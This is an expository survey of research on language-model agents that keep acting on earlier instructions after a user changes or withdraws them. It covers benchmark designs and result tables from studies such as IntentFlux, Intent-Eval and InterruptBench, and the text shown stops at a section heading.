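# How language-model agents hold on to earlier instructions after the user changes the task

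## What does it mean for an agent to anchor on an earlier instruction?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action (a tool call, a click, an edit to a file), receives the result and chooses again, until it writes a closing reply. The program around the model, called the scaffold, controls what the model sees, when it runs and how its actions take effect. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it observed, wrote and did. Tasks can last minutes or hours, and users may change them partway through by adding a condition, correcting a mistake or dropping something they asked for at the start. An agent anchors on an earlier instruction when that instruction, or work that followed from it, keeps shaping what the agent does after the user has replaced or withdrawn the instruction.

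### Where the goal sits

The usual agent design adds each new instruction to a list that still contains the earlier ones, and has no separate slot for the current goal that a new instruction could overwrite. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a list of standing instructions, tool descriptions, some facts about the working environment, and, at the end, the user's message. It sends the list to the model, which responds with a tool call. The scaffold runs the call, appends both the call and its output, and sends the whole list back. When the user writes again, the scaffold appends the agent's last reply and the new message in the same way.

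Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex does this deliberately, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the text has not changed. Even when the working directory changes, Codex keeps the old message and appends another with the new directory. The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that has passed a set length with a shorter list that represents it.

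When the user changes the task, the model receives the change as one more message at the end of a text that still contains the full first request and everything the agent wrote and did because of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that after a few corrections, the current task "no longer exists in one authoritative place". It is spread across the initial request, the later qualifications, the rejected proposals, the tool results and the model's own accounts of what it and the user decided.

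OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions first by who gave them. Among instructions of equal rank, explicit ones take priority over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. So if a user makes two contradictory explicit requests, the model should follow the later one. But it has to apply this rule at every step, while the text it is working from still contains both requests. The rule also covers only instructions, not unfinished work such as a half-completed web form.

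### A flight, before and after

The following example is adapted from *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 web tasks in which the user's goal changes partway through. A user asks an agent for a daytime flight from Los Angeles to Boston on 12 May for under $400. The agent opens a travel site, filters for morning departures, writes a shortlist of three flights, recommends the 9:15, and starts filling in the booking form with the passenger's name, the date and the flight. Then the user writes, "Actually, make it an overnight flight instead."

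Four things may now be out of date. The first and most obvious is "daytime", which is now a superseded requirement, one that a later message has replaced or withdrawn. The active goal, the set of requirements still in force after every change, is now an overnight trip from Los Angeles to Boston on 12 May for under $400.

The agent also made assumptions based on the requirement. A morning departure reaches Boston the same evening, so the agent may have inferred that the user needs a hotel on the night of the 12th. It may also have ruled out an airline that only flies late. The user never stated these assumptions and may not know the agent made them, so the user is unlikely to retract them.

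The partial outputs (the shortlist and the recommendation) also depend on the old requirement. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that such conclusions can remain after the requirement behind them has changed, and that even a summary of the conversation may preserve them, because they look consistent with everything around them. For example, "The 9:15 is the best option" does not mention the daytime requirement it was based on.

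The last of these, the world state, is everything outside the model that its actions have changed, which here means the filter and the form. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InterruptBench, its benchmark of interrupted web tasks. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map site. It had filled in a starting point and computed the route when the user specified that the trip should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the "From" field and the computed route kept the old origin, and the agent reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recomputed the route before answering. Zou and colleagues class the user's message as an addition, so the outdated origin was an assumption that the agent had typed into the page.

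World state also differs from the other three in how far an agent can repair it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates it from the agent's context, which a scaffold can always cut back to an earlier point. By contrast, the agent may be able to cancel a booked ticket for a fee, but it may not be able to undo a settled payment. If the agent had already bought a non-refundable seat on the 9:15, the old request would still affect the outcome, however well the agent understood the new one.

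Agents also differ in whether they write a separate plan. A reactive agent does not, and chooses each action from the record so far. A plan-first agent lists its steps before acting, then follows the list, revising it on request or when a step fails. Its plan may still include "compare morning departures" as step two after the user changes the task, which leaves one more partial output to correct. Zhai and colleagues note that the standard designs of both kinds treat the first query as the complete task.

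### Kinds of revision

A revision is any message during a task that changes what the user wants. An addition introduces a new requirement and leaves the others unchanged. An override replaces an earlier requirement with a different one, and a conditional override does so only if the agent finds during the task that some condition is true. A retraction withdraws a requirement without replacing it. The table shows each type applied to the original flight request.

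| The user writes | Type | Active goal afterwards (Los Angeles to Boston, 12 May, under $400, plus …) |
|---|---|---|
| "Nonstop flights only." | Addition | daytime, nonstop |
| "Actually, make it an overnight flight instead." | Override | overnight |
| "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight is fine." | Conditional override | daytime, or overnight also allowed, depending on the fares |
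| "The time of day doesn't matter after all." | Retraction | nothing further |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues express the same idea with set operations, treating the goal as a finite set $G$ of separate requirements. Adding a requirement $g$ gives $G \cup \{g\}$, deleting it gives $G \setminus \{g\}$, and replacing it with $g'$ gives $(G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, applies the edits in order and grades the agent against the resulting goal.

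Conditional overrides do not fit this scheme until the agent has looked something up, because the message alone does not determine the set. In DynaRev the condition is either a numerical threshold, such as the $150 above, or the existence of some option, such as an item being in stock, and the agent has to check the web page to see whether the condition is met. Until it has compared fares, the morning shortlist might still be right.

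When the user retracts a requirement, anchoring can be hard to detect from the agent's answer. The 9:15 flight is still a good choice for a user who no longer cares about the time of day. If the agent left the morning filter on and never saw a cheaper evening flight, the withdrawn requirement influenced its choice, but the answer may still pass every check. Zou and colleagues tested agents that never received the user's revision and scored them against the final goal. Success stayed near zero for most models when the missing message was an override, but was clearly higher when it was a retraction. IntentFlux addresses this problem by keeping a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

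These works use different terms, so their results are easy to misread when compared. Zou and colleagues use "revision" only for the correction of a mistaken request, which is roughly an override. DynaRev includes additions and both kinds of override but no retractions.

### Anchoring

An agent anchors on an earlier instruction when superseded requirements, or assumptions and outputs that depended on them, continue to influence its later actions or answer. The closest published definition is of "intent drift", a term Zhang, Cao and colleagues use when superseded parts of the user's intent still influence the final answer or tool action.

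An agent anchors on an earlier instruction when it would have acted differently without that instruction. It may still have read and remembered the new one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an example from a simulated household in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took a recorded episode, kept its history of actions, and replaced the task description with a different task, to put two cellphones in the safe. A model they had trained on demonstrations that each began by restating the task correctly restated the new one, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording. The old task's wording was no longer anywhere in the text, so the history of actions taken under it was apparently enough to produce the old behavior. The model was small (8 billion parameters) and heavily trained on one environment, and no user announced the change,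 so the case does not show how often a large commercial agent would do this. It does show that a correct restatement of the goal is weak evidence that the agent will pursue it. The flight agent could write "the user now wants an overnight flight" and still press Continue on the form for the 9:15.

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates of a quantity to stay too close to a starting number, even an arbitrary one, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. An agent's anchoring on an earlier instruction is different because the instruction was binding when the user gave it and need not involve a number. The shared name is not evidence that the two have the same cause.

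### Persistence that is correct

An agent should keep most of what it carries over when the user revises a task. "Make it an overnight flight" doesn't change the cities, the date or the price limit. The passenger's name and the date on the form are still right, but the filter and the chosen flight are wrong. DynaRev builds this into its tasks by dividing requirements into core ones, which define what the task is about (the destination, the type of product), and preferences, such as colour or price range. A revision can override only the preferences.

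One workable test is to check which requirements each part of the agent's work depends on. If they are all still in force, that part should stay. If any has been superseded, the agent should reconsider the part, though it may still be worth keeping, as the 9:15 might be after a retraction.

The $400 limit stands until the user changes it, though the test does not settle everything. The user may have chosen $400 with daytime fares in mind and may now expect to pay less, but they have not said so, and an agent that quietly lowers the limit is guessing.

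### Failures that look the same

An agent that books the wrong flight after the user revises a request may have anchored on the earlier instruction, or it may just be bad at booking flights. To find out which, researchers can compare its performance with a fresh run, in which the agent gets the final goal from the start. This comparison matters because ordinary failure is common. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave eight recent models the final version of 125 tasks in a single message, with no earlier requirements to anchor on, the models earned full credit on only 58 to 64 percent of them.

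Conversation length may also contribute, since every revision adds to it and models may do worse on long conversations in general. IntentFlux tests this with a control in which the user states the final goal in the first message, then sends neutral confirmations that nothing has changed until the conversation has as many turns as the one with real revisions. The average score was 0.734, against 0.778 for a single message, and scores fell far more in conversations with real revisions. This rules out the number of turns as the main explanation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate the effect of replaced requirements from that of withdrawn ones, or from the wording of the messages.

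Sometimes an agent keeps to an earlier instruction because the user's revision is unclear. If the user writes "something later, please", an agent that switches to a 1 p.m. departure still meets the daytime requirement, and quite possibly the user meant it to. "A red-eye would save me a hotel night" is even harder to interpret, because it may be a request or a passing thought. A rule that puts explicit instructions ahead of implicit ones would favour the original "daytime". It is sensible to ask the user in such cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Test dialogues can be ambiguous too. An audit of the IntentFlux test set recovered the intended final goal in 95 percent of cases, so the dialogue itself may be unclear in a few of the rest.

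The last failure that can be mistaken for anchoring is its opposite, in which an agent follows the newest message so closely that it drops requirements still in force. It might, for example, book an overnight flight for $620. A pass-or-fail grade gives that booking and the 9:15 the same result, although the $620 ticket breaks a limit that still applies and the 9:15 obeys one that has lapsed. Graders have to check each requirement separately to tell the two errors apart. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones in this way, and cite DeepSeek-V3.1, whose success rate fell from 21.21 percent with two interruptions to 20.61 percent with three. That is a difference of one task out of 165, too little to establish the point.

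## Do models in conversation keep assumptions the user has withdrawn?

An ordinary conversation involves no half-filled form or booked ticket, so an earlier instruction can affect the answer only through the text the model reads. Conversation is therefore well suited to controlled comparisons. Researchers give a model a problem with a known answer in a single message, which serves as the fresh run. Then they reach the same problem through a dialogue in which the user adds, changes or withdraws details, and compare the scores. Models are much less accurate in the dialogues. Requirements that no longer apply seem to cause some of the loss, but it is hard to say how much, because a model can fail such a dialogue for several other reasons.

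### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that several later ones build on. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", short statements that together carry the same information as the original. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting.

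For most tasks, another model (GPT-4o-mini) played the user. It released at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. The model under test was not told that more shards were coming. Whenever it gave a complete answer, a program extracted and graded it, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out.

The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents. The tests covered fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39 percent lower when models received the instruction in shards than when they received it in a single message. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93 percent of the time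 from the full instruction and 46 percent from the shards.

The rewording accounts for little of the drop, since models kept 95 percent of their original score when the researchers put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. The grading also favoured the conversations on pass-or-fail tasks, because a model could make several attempts in a conversation but only one when given a single message.

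Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model. In conversation, the score in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. So a model could often solve the problem in conversation, but whether it did depended heavily on how that particular conversation went. Turning down the randomness in the models' output did not fix this, since one different word in an early reply can change every later reply. At the lowest setting, the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini shrank to between 3 and 7 points with a single message but stayed around 30 points in conversation.

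Laban and colleagues' explanation is that models answer too early. They propose a full solution before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on the failed attempt when the missing details arrive. As a result, the final answers tend to be long and "bloated". Longer replies also contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with things the user asked for. The results of a seventh task, translation, fit this account. Each message added two more sentences to translate without making the earlier output wrong, and neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document.

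The experiment is indirect evidence about anchoring, though. The user adds information but never withdraws any, so the assumptions that persist are the model's own guesses. The experiment also did not control when the models answered, so an early answer and a low score could have a common cause, such as a first message that was especially easy to misread.

### Whether an early answer sticks

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 diagnostic cases into pieces and varied when 11 models saw the question. In one version, the models saw the question and answer options first, with an instruction to wait until they had enough information. In the other, they saw the same evidence in the same order, but the question came last.

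Many models answered without waiting for the full case. Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, answered 99.9 percent of cases before it had read anything about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7 percent. Laboratory results were a strong trigger for early answers. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75 percent of the time when the results came near the start, compared with 14 percent when they came in the middle and 8 percent at the end.

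The table gives accuracy for four models on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All four eventually answered almost every case, so the columns cover nearly the same ones.

| Model | First answer, question shown first (%) | Final answer, question shown first (%) | Answer, question shown last (%) | Whole case in one message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
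| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Med42-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Med42-8B | 38.7 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

In both middle columns, the model has read all the evidence by the time it gives the answer, but when the question came first, it could commit to a diagnosis along the way. Putting the question first lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 0.2 points and o4-mini's by 1.2, but Med42-70B's by 10.7 and Med42-8B's by 13.6. The two OpenAI models abandoned their premature diagnoses almost completely, while the medical models kept some of theirs.

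When GPT-5-mini changed its answer on these cases, it usually improved. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7 percent. The small Qwen2.5-3B got worse more often than it improved, with 16.0 percent of its cases getting worse and 9.6 percent improving.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn "do not recover". The kind of answer required probably explains part of the difference. A model can replace a multiple-choice diagnosis by naming another option, but it has to rewrite a Python function built on a wrong guess, and parts of the old version may survive. Laban and colleagues expected models to get lost mainly in tasks where they have to produce and rework something. However, the user did not change the request in either experiment.

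### Corrected details and switched tasks

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) added changes in what the user wants. They take a problem from an existing benchmark, treat it as the user's final request, and have a model invent a conversation that leads to it. Because the conversation always ends with the original problem, the benchmark's own grader can mark the final answer.

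Three things can happen during the conversation. The user may reveal a detail late, as in the earlier experiment. The user may correct a detail, which is called an override, for instance by asking for a restaurant in New York and then changing that to Brooklyn. Or the user may switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after asking the model to find one, with some of the details carrying over. For overrides, a verification step rejected invented values that merely added to the true one, because the old value had to be wrong once the user had given the new one.

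The main experiment used two events of each type, making seven user messages in all, and tested nine models. Tack and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 with each type of event on its own. The results for GPT-5.5, the stronger of the two, were:

| Conversation | Maths (%) | Database queries (%) | Document search (%) | Software repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
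| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details corrected | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six events | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Scores fell little when the user corrected an earlier value. GPT-5.5 lost two to four points on three of the benchmarks and gained four on software repair, a difference of two tasks out of 50. GPT-5.1 lost nothing on database queries and 1.5 points on maths, but fell from 72 to 62 percent on software repair. If models routinely kept using a value after the user had replaced it, scores should have fallen much more.

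However, the corrections were unusually clear. Most came from templates that opened with a phrase like "Wait, I need to correct that" and then restated the whole condition with its new value. A real user might just write "Brooklyn, actually" without saying what it replaces.

Switching tasks hurt GPT-5.5's performance more, at least in maths and database queries. Tack and colleagues stopped GPT-5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations and asked it to state what the user currently wanted. A judge marked 96 percent of its statements correct in conversations with two corrections, but only 82 percent in those with two switches. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working out the current goal, before the model starts solving the problem.

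After a switch, the model has to drop the previous question and keep the details that still apply. It can fail at either, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it was still pursuing the old task. Models did better when the conversation ended right after a switch than when the user then revealed or corrected something else, which suggests that they were losing details. Tack and colleagues interpret this as trouble combining what the user said before the switch with what came after it, which is closer to forgetting than to anchoring on the old task.

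Adding messages did not by itself lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0 percent of the maths problems in four-message conversations with one event of each type, and 87.5 percent when three repeated messages that changed nothing were added. When three more real events replaced the repeated messages, it solved 82.0 percent. Letting the model reason before each reply made little difference (82.0 percent with reasoning in the full conversations and 83.0 percent without).

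The worst results in the main experiment are the least informative, because they may reflect a limit on tool calls more than confusion about what the user wanted. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored 72, 84 and 56 percent on software repair from a single message, but all three scored zero once the conversation included all six events. Several models used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly by searching through files.

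### Changes the user decides against

People also suggest changes and then withdraw them. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Intent-Eval to test how models handle this. The benchmark contains 414 tasks adapted from the ones that Laban and colleagues had split into shards.

In one example, the user wants to buy four bags, and the correct total is $300. After the user mentions the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways: the user goes on to the next detail, sends two messages that clarify the number of bags without changing it, proposes two bags instead but then rejects the idea, or proposes two bags and accepts the change. The correct total becomes $150 only in the last case. The user then gives the remaining details as before, and the benchmark scores the final reply.

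Chen and colleagues also wrote single-message versions, including some in which the user states the original task, proposes the change and decides on it. The table gives average accuracy across eight models.

| What the user says about the detail | Task spread over several messages (%) | Task in one message (%) |
|---|---|---|
| States it once | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| States it, then clarifies it | 51.0 | not tested |
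| Proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9 | 85.1 |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| States the changed detail from the start | not tested | 90.9 |

Spreading the task over several messages again caused the largest drop, from 91.7 to 55.4 percent, and this result now covers recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the conversations, a proposal that the user made and then rejected lowered performance the most, by 8.1 points. This seems odd, since a user who proposes two bags and then decides against it wants the same thing as before.

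The extra conversation accounts for some of the 8.1-point drop. The clarifications changed nothing and offered no competing value, yet they lowered scores by 4.4 points. That leaves a drop of 3.6 points for the rejected proposal and 1.1 for the accepted one, the latter being about 37 of the 3,312 answers in its condition. An accepted change did hardly more harm than a clarification, which is consistent with the small drop that Tack and colleagues found after corrections.

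The single-message results are stronger evidence because the model had not yet written anything, so it had no earlier answer to stay consistent with or build on. A rejected proposal lowered scores by 7.5 points, and an accepted one lowered them by 5.7 compared with stating the changed task directly. Having both values in the text was apparently enough to cause errors. Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, meaning that the model treats something the user mentioned as if it were in force. Among the new errors that appeared after accepted and rejected proposals, the wrong answers often contained the replaced or rejected content, which is more direct evidence of the confusion than a drop in the score. The study had no single-message version with a harmless clarification, so some of the loss may come from the text being longer and more roundabout.

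Results varied widely between models. When results are pooled by model, rejected proposals in conversation lowered scores by 2.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 9.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 18.6 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen3-8B also lost 18.6 points when everything was in one message. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about a point higher after accepted changes than in uninterrupted conversations.

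Claude Sonnet 5's results also show why the clarifications are an unreliable baseline. On coding tasks, it solved 88 percent in uninterrupted conversations but 58 percent when the user clarified the function's name. It solved 88 percent after an accepted change to the name and 81 percent after a rejected one. An old requirement cannot explain the 30-point fall after clarifications, because the requirement never changed and the user never suggested an alternative. Something else about those messages disrupted the model, so subtracting their effect from the results for accepted and rejected changes gives only a rough estimate of the effect of an old requirement.

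Training can reduce these losses. Chen and colleagues trained four models on full dialogues to match what the same models would write if they saw only the final task in one message, and average accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for fewer than 50 steps on maths conversations with changing requests, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its score rose from 64 to 76 percent, and it did no worse on single messages. Both gains are for conversations as a whole, so they could come as easily from handling scattered information better as from dropping old requirements.

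### IntentFlux

IntentFlux, the benchmark by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, deliberately includes requirements that the user later changes or withdraws, and it penalizes models that still follow them. A "variant" is a plausible value, such as a different programming language, that the user later replaces (an override). A "decoy" is a plausible extra requirement that the user later withdraws (a retraction).

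As mentioned earlier, a decoy qualifies only if obeying it changes the grade. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a list in its original order, and the user at some point asks for the list to be sorted but later withdraws the request. This decoy qualifies because a function that still sorts the list will fail the tests. A withdrawn request for code comments would not qualify, because the function passes with or without them.

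Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the user. It mixes changes to different requirements, as a person might, and finishes by asking for the answer without restating the requirements. Zhang, Cao and colleagues set three levels of difficulty, allowing up to one, three or five variants for each requirement and the same number of decoys. The actual numbers were lower because not every candidate fitted the conversation. In a trial on 627 tasks, the hard dialogues averaged 2.2 variants and 2.5 decoys. They were also longer, at 37 turns compared with 13 for the easy ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score in that trial fell from 0.476 on the easy dialogues to 0.419 on the medium ones and 0.384 on the hard ones.

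The main comparison uses a separate set of 125 tasks and counts only perfect answers. For each task $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model earns full credit and 0 otherwise. The gap between the fresh run and the conversation with revisions is then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i^{\text{fresh}} - c_i^{\text{revised}}\right)$$

where $N$ is 125. Both runs use the same model, final goal and grader. If a model fails a task either way, that task adds nothing to the gap, so ordinary incompetence cancels out. A gap of 0.4 means that revisions cost the model full credit on 40 percent of the tasks, after subtracting any that it solved only in the conversation.

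| Model | Fresh run | Hard | Medium | Easy | Gap, fresh minus hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.184 | 0.240 | 0.344 | 0.408 (0.304 to 0.512) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.200 | 0.376 | 0.368 | 0.384 (0.296 to 0.472) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.320 | 0.384 | 0.368 (0.280 to 0.456) |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.232 | 0.304 | 0.368 | 0.344 (0.264 to 0.432) |
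| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.376 | 0.384 (0.304 to 0.472) |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.392 (0.304 to 0.480) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.192 | 0.312 | 0.448 | 0.448 (0.360 to 0.536) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.288 | 0.360 (0.280 to 0.448) |

Every model lost a lot, with gaps between 0.344 and 0.448 at the hard level. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by gap. Even on the easy dialogues, which allowed at most one variant per requirement and one decoy, every model lost at least 19 points.

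The fresh scores understate the models' ability. Of the 125 tasks, 42 ask for a table caption or a summary. Graders score these on a sliding scale, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned a perfect score on one. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks from a single message, but only 33 after a hard dialogue.

Function-calling tasks, in which the model has to write a correct call to a software tool, were an exception to the downward trend. In the 627-task trial, their average score rose from 0.657 on easy dialogues to 0.705 on hard ones, which had more changes, while the score on one set of programming tasks fell from 0.582 to 0.273. This is possibly because a function call has a named place for each value, which may make it easier to see what a new value replaces. Revisions still did harm in a separate test on 21 function-calling tasks, where Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.952 from a single message and 0.667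 after a conversation with revisions.

The harder dialogues are also longer, so length may account for some of their difficulty. In the length control from the previous section, padding the conversation with neutral confirmations lowered Qwen3.5-122B's average score only from 0.778 to 0.734, while real revisions over the same number of turns lowered it to 0.469. The 0.044 drop from padding is close to the 4.4-point drop from clarifications in Intent-Eval, although the two benchmarks score answers differently.

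Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not say which difficulty level the 0.469 is for, and it matches none of their other averages for this model. One of their tables gives 0.288, 0.240 and 0.232 for easy, medium and hard, and another gives 0.367 for medium. The first three may be mistakes, because they equal the model's full-credit rates, and partial credit for captions and summaries should have raised the averages. The other seven models averaged between 0.400 and 0.569 on easy dialogues and between 0.257 and 0.360 on hard ones, so 0.469 looks most like an easy-level score. If it is, the control probably rules out length as the main problem in conversations of about 13 turns, but not in conversations of 37.

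The control results also differed for maths. On the 21 problems, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 with padding alone, and real revisions did not lower it further. Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. GPT-5.1 did not have this problem with repeated messages in Tack and colleagues' maths conversations, so the effect may depend on the model or on how the user phrases the filler.

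The gap does not show why a particular answer was wrong. Under the rule about decoys, a model that obeys one always loses marks, but a model can also lose marks without obeying any. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that models often left withdrawn requirements out of the final answer. In function calls, a common failure after an override was to put the new value in the wrong place, which means the model had noticed the change but applied it badly. The benchmark therefore shows that revisions cause a large loss, but obeying old requirements could account for a fairly small share of it. The loss is not confined to written answers, since the same researchers found a smaller one when they tested a model with live tools. A scaffold that keeps a running list of active requirements recovered only part of the loss.

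### When the newest message counts for too much

Some of the evidence points away from anchoring. Laban and colleagues found that models give too much weight to the first and last turns of a conversation and neglect the middle. Extra weight on the first turn would help an old requirement survive, but extra weight on the last would help the user's revision if it comes last. If the user changes the destination in the fourth message and mentions a seat preference in the eighth, the new destination is in the part that models tend to neglect.

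In other cases, a model should keep its earlier judgement. Fang and colleagues cite *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which found that models in medical conversations may drop a correct early assessment in favour of a later suggestion. The model should weigh that suggestion against the evidence because it is a claim about the patient, whereas a revision is an instruction that the user is entitled to have followed. A model that went along with whatever it read last would look good at handling revisions and bad at diagnosis.

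Other models seem unstable rather than stuck on their first answer. OLMo-2-7B, another small model in the medical benchmark, changed its answer between its first and final attempts in 93 percent of the MedQA cases. It went from right to wrong (19.2 percent of cases) about as often as from wrong to right (17.6 percent).

The rejected proposals in Intent-Eval may also be relevant here. If the user asks for four bags, suggests two and then rejects the suggestion, a model that calculates the price of two bags ($150) instead of four is following the more recent number, unless the rejection repeated the original one. If the user accepts the change, a model that still calculates the price of four bags ($300) is anchoring. The wrong totals would therefore show which mistake a model had made. In conversation, rejected proposals lowered scores by 2.5 points more than accepted ones, so models on this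 benchmark were, if anything, too quick to adopt the newer value.

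## What do agents do when the user changes a task they are carrying out?

When an agent has already clicked, typed or edited something, a new message from the user can conflict with both the earlier text and the current state of a web page or file. Agents in the experiments below often acted on such messages, but they completed the revised web tasks only 18 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the model. They would have failed some of the time even if the task had not changed, and few of the experiments measured how often. The evidence that replacing a requirement is harder than adding one is also weaker than it first looks.

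### Interrupting a web task

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks whose correct answers people had already verified. The tasks run on copies of a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a shop's administration pages. A program grades each attempt by checking the agent's answer, the page it ended on or the state of the site.

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote every task in three ways. For an addition, the opening request leaves out a detail; for an override, it contains a mistake, such as the wrong date or product; and for a retraction, it includes an extra condition. The user's later message always corrects the request to match the original task, so all three versions have the same final goal and correct answer.

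Each message also had to change the correct answer, because otherwise an agent could ignore the user and still pass. The researchers reviewed every message by hand to check this.

To decide when to interrupt the agent, the researchers first let it carry out the opening request to the end. They then replayed the first 60 percent of its actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. For example, an agent that originally took ten actions got the message after six. Anything the agent had typed or opened by then stayed in the browser.

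The table compares the interrupted runs with no-update runs, in which the agent never received the message. The percentages come from adding up Zou and colleagues' counts of the tasks that each model passed with the message, without it, or both ways.

| Model | Addition: no update (%) | Addition: message received (%) | Override: no update (%) | Override: message received (%) | Retraction: no update (%) | Retraction: message received (%) |
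|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 2.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 38.2 | 4.8 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 26.7 | 0.6 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5 | 21.8 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 19.4 |

Agents almost never passed an override task unless they were given the correction, so in nearly every success after an override, the agent used the new value. Opus 4.5 passed 4 tasks without the correction and 89 with it.

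A pass after a retraction is much weaker evidence that the agent adapted to the change. Opus 4.5 passed 30.3 percent of these tasks without learning that the user had dropped the condition. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that every message must be necessary. Either some of the extra conditions did not change the correct answer, or the agents had been neglecting those conditions from the start.

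The number of actions is better evidence that agents respond to retractions. All six models took fewer actions on average when they received the message, from 1.7 fewer for Mistral Large 3 to 8.1 fewer for Opus 4.5, which went from 20.2 to 12.1. Apparently they had at least partly stopped working on the withdrawn condition. But the message also did some harm. Across the six models, agents failed 45 of the 203 retraction tasks they had passed in the no-update runs, though some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

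Zou and colleagues also measured how quickly agents finished after the interruption. If $\tau_i$ is the number of further actions the agent needs to complete task $i$, the success rate within $k$ actions is

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. After an addition, Opus 4.5 reached about 50 percent within 10 actions and 55 percent within 30. Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40 to 44 percent over the same range, and Haiku 4.5 from 33 to 38. The curves for overrides and retractions also flattened after about ten actions. An agent that had not finished by then rarely did, even though it often kept trying. On the addition tasks that Haiku 4.5 failed with and without the message, it took only about one more action on average after receiving it, but wrote some 2,600 more tokens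 (word fragments).

### Work left over from the old request

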